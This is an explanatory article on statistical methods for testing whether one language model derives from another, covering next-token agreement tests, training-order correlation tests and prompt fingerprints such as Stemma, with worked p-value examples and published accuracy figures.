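An investigator who links two models needs to know how often the same method would link unrelated ones. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what holds if there is no link. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if that statement is true. What a small p-value shows therefore depends on the null hypothesis. Most such tests look for copied weights, as when someone makes the suspect model by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another model. They are designed for an investigator who can only send prompts to the suspect model.

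### Agreement on the next token

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares only the first token of each reply. The investigator sends the same incomplete sentences to the suspect model and its possible parent. The sentences allow many continuations, because even unrelated models would almost all complete "To be or not to" the same way. The models' agreement is the share of prompts on which both produce the same next token.

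The investigator then measures the suspect's agreement with several control models in the same way. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. A z-test compares the two shares:

z = (a − c) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

Here a is the suspect's agreement with its possible parent, c is its agreement with the control, m is the average of a and c, and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts. Invented results for three controls are below.

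| Control | Agreement with suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 36% | 7.2 | under 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 46% | 2.7 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| A | 47% | 2.2 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

Running several tests makes a chance success more likely, so the limits in the last column correct for this. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 divided by three, the next at most 0.05 divided by two, and the largest at most 0.05. All three p-values are within their limits, so the investigator concludes that the suspect derives from the possible parent. If control A had agreed on 49% of prompts, its p-value would have been 0.09 and the investigator would not have reached this conclusion.

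Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivations (its recall). On the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

In the invented example, with 10,000 prompts, the difference between 52% and 49% would have a p-value of about 0.00001, and the test would be positive for derivation. The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. If two models are more alike for a reason other than derivation, using more prompts makes a false positive more likely.

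### Choosing the controls

The controls should account for those other reasons. Nikolić and colleagues recommend models that match the possible parent's purpose and abilities but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. But in their experiments, they used every pretrained model in each of two collections, 10 in one and 57 in the other. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which includes models specialised in medicine or code. If none of the controls writes code, two unrelated coding models can look like parent and child.

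The researchers also warn that models trained on similar data may behave alike and cause false positives. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. It compares Pythia 1.4B with a model of the same size trained separately on the same text collection with duplicates removed. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while none of ten controls agreed with Pythia on more than 64.5%. The test wrongly linked them, with a p-value of about 0.00001. One model fine-tuned from Pythia agreed with it on only 77.1% of prompts, so no fixed threshold for agreement could have classified both models correctly.

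A control model trained on the same text could have prevented this mistake, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that such controls can also hide real derivations.

Testing a long list of possible parents one by one makes a false match more likely. If each of 50 unrelated candidates had an independent 5% chance of a false match, at least one would match 92% of the time. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the whole list together. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. For each prompt, the test shuffles the distances among the candidates to see how close the nearest one would be by chance. If the actual nearest candidate is closer than that, it is moved to a set of likely ancestors and the test is repeated on the rest.

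With 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the final set contained both ancestors in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members. When there was at most one true ancestor, longer candidate lists gave worse results, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to similar models, such as those from the same family. Their null hypothesis is still about closeness, so rejecting it doesn't establish why a candidate is close.

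### Correlation with the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test relies on the order of the training data, which normally differs between separate runs on the same text because developers usually shuffle it. Models memorize text from late in training better than text from early on, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. A model from another run may have memorized the same passages, but how well it memorized each one should not depend on where that passage fell in the first model's shuffle.

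The developer of the possible parent takes a random sample of passages from its training records and notes when the model saw each one. For every passage, it computes

score = log-probability under the suspect − log-probability under a reference model

As in Rawat and colleagues' method, the reference model corrects for text that any model can easily predict. The developer then ranks the passages by score and by position in training, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

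The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the developer's training run. If so, every order of the passages was equally likely, and the p-value is the share of orders that give at least as high a correlation. With four passages there are 24 orders. If the suspect's scores rise in training order, only that order gives so high a correlation, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. If two neighbouring passages are swapped, four orders give at least as high a correlation, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17.

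The real correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a large sample of n passages, z is roughly the correlation times √n. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 gives a z of 1, which could easily arise by chance. With a million passages, the same correlation gives a z of 10, which chance would practically never produce.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion weights. They report p-values of at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases, although their tables contain seven exceptions. Four of these were small Pythia derivatives, and in three of the four, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone could therefore hide a model's origin through such fine-tuning, but the model's quality would suffer.

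The test also correctly separated the two Pythia models that the next-token test had linked. Both models had learned from nearly the same text, but in different orders. Pythia 1.4B had a p-value of 0.15 when tested against the training order of the model trained on deduplicated text. Shared data can't explain a significant result if the shuffle was random and the suspect's developer did not use the same order.

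That last condition matters for some research models. Several of the PolyPythia models followed the original Pythia's data order, so a match with that order would not by itself show that they had copied its finished weights. For commercial models, whose developers don't publish the order, an accidental match seems very unlikely.

The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, a widely used 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model was trained on the version of the dataset without duplicates. But how well it remembered training examples correlated clearly with their order in the full version (p of about 10⁻⁶⁰), and not with their order in the version without duplicates (p = 0.91).

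A badly chosen reference model does less harm here than a badly chosen control does in the next-token test. A poor match makes real descendants harder to detect, but it doesn't create false links as long as the reference is independent of the training order. In one comparison with 20 million tokens, a Pythia derivation check had a p-value of 0.2 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a closely matched Pythia model.

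Later work supports the idea that small traces of training persist. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, using coin flips to decide which document of each matched pair to include. Training on a document once raised the probability the model assigned to it on average, and 89% of this effect remained after the full post-training recipe. The effect was rarely clear enough to show whether a particular document had been included, which is consistent with the training-order test needing to combine many passages.

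### What the training-order test requires

The investigator needs at least a sample of the training data and the order in which the model was trained on it. Few companies publish this, so the developer usually has to run the test itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

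The test works best with the suspect model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The researchers showed that an investigator can estimate these probabilities from the tokens the model generates. With one generated token for each of 3 million passages, they obtained a p-value of 0.00016 when they tested OLMo 7B against its own training order. They estimated that a typical test with token probabilities would cost about $180 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices, so access to the training records is a bigger obstacle than money.

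Sometimes a developer has only text that it suspects came from its model, such as social media posts. One version of the test counts the phrases that the text shares with the data from each stage of training. This version needed over a million tokens to bring the typical p-value below 0.05, even for unmodified output from a Pythia checkpoint. Another version retrains copies of the model on a reshuffled final portion of the data and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the copies. With OLMo 2 7B and two copies, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of trials.

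### Prompts that should not transfer

Other researchers look for prompts that produce a distinctive answer from a model and its descendants but not from unrelated models. They call a set of such prompts a fingerprint. A prompt that also works on unrelated models is useless as evidence of descent, although an attacker would prefer it because it works on more models.

Early fingerprinting methods used the same kind of automatic search as the 2023 suffix attacks. TRAP (2024) searched for a prompt that made a model produce a chosen random string. It aimed to recognise one exact model, so it often missed fine-tuned versions. ProFLingo (2024) was meant to detect a model's descendants as well. But Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that its prompts for Mistral 7B v0.1 worked better on v0.2, which they describe as separately trained, than on any fine-tuned version of v0.1.

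*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison. The method optimises prompts to switch the protected model from its normal answer to one it would otherwise rarely choose, then checks whether the suspect model makes the same switch. Across four model families, its average AUC for separating related from unrelated models was 0.986, compared with 0.793 for TRAP and 0.888 for ProFLingo. Very strong prompts also tended to work on independent models, so the method stops the search early. This matches the earlier finding that strong attacks transfer widely whether or not the models are related.

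Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, need no optimised prompts. They start with 3,000 ordinary exam questions and look for ones that the source model gets wrong in an unusual way. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the source model each question four times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and keep questions on which it usually chooses the same wrong answer.
2. Drop questions on which an unrelated model chooses that answer at least half the time, then select the 40 that best combine a firm preference in the source with rarity in the unrelated model.
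3. Ask the suspect these 40 questions in all four orders, and calculate how many of its 160 answers match the source's wrong answers.

The choice of questions matters because unrelated models often share mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B's chat version gave the source's answer on 32 of 40 random questions, and a separately developed Qwen3 model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the chat version gave the source's answer on 39 and the Qwen3 model on 10.

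The full test covered 770 pairs of models. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.751 for random questions. At a threshold that falsely linked at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of related pairs. Taken at face value, a match at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 88 and would raise a prior probability of 0.3 to 0.97. But that ratio is uncertain because 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs is only about six, the pairs involve only 14 source models, and Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on the same pairs. Unlike the training-order test, Stemma has no exact p-value, so its false-positive rate could be different for other models.

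Published accuracy depends heavily on test conditions. Zhang and colleagues also tried the next-token method, using the raw agreement rate without control models. Its AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556, close to guessing, when chat models received prompts in their usual chat format. Outsiders normally have to use that format with commercial chatbots. Another fingerprint, ZeroPrint, had an AUC of 0.91 in Wu and colleagues' test and 0.62 in Zhang and colleagues' main test.

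It scored 0.72 in a third test, reported in *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method makes small spelling changes to a prompt and compares how two models' answers change, after subtracting each model's average change. This method reached an AUC of 0.776 and detected 40% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Shared recipes and shared data

None of these methods can establish that two companies used the same training recipe or bought data from the same supplier. Such links can raise next-token agreement, and the next-token test would mistake them for derivation unless well-chosen controls removed their effect. The training-order test ignores them by design. Stemma's evaluation deliberately included three groups of Qwen models with similar architectures and recipes, and counted matches between the groups as errors.

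The fingerprint results also provide little evidence about detecting training on a competitor's outputs. Zhang and colleagues' collection includes a Mistral model distilled from a DeepSeek model, but they count it as related to Mistral because it started from Mistral's weights. The collection doesn't include the DeepSeek teacher, so the results don't show whether Stemma would link the distilled model to it. An investigator would still need the methods for identifying a teacher, which carry a higher risk of false accusations.

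Banaei and colleagues' experiment suggests a direct test for shared training data. Thirteen matched pairs of documents were enough to detect training on a collection with 80% probability at a 5% significance level. An investigator could run such a test on each of two models to check whether both trained on the same collection. But the test requires comparable documents that the models did not train on and a closely matched reference model, and outsiders rarely have either for commercial chatbots.
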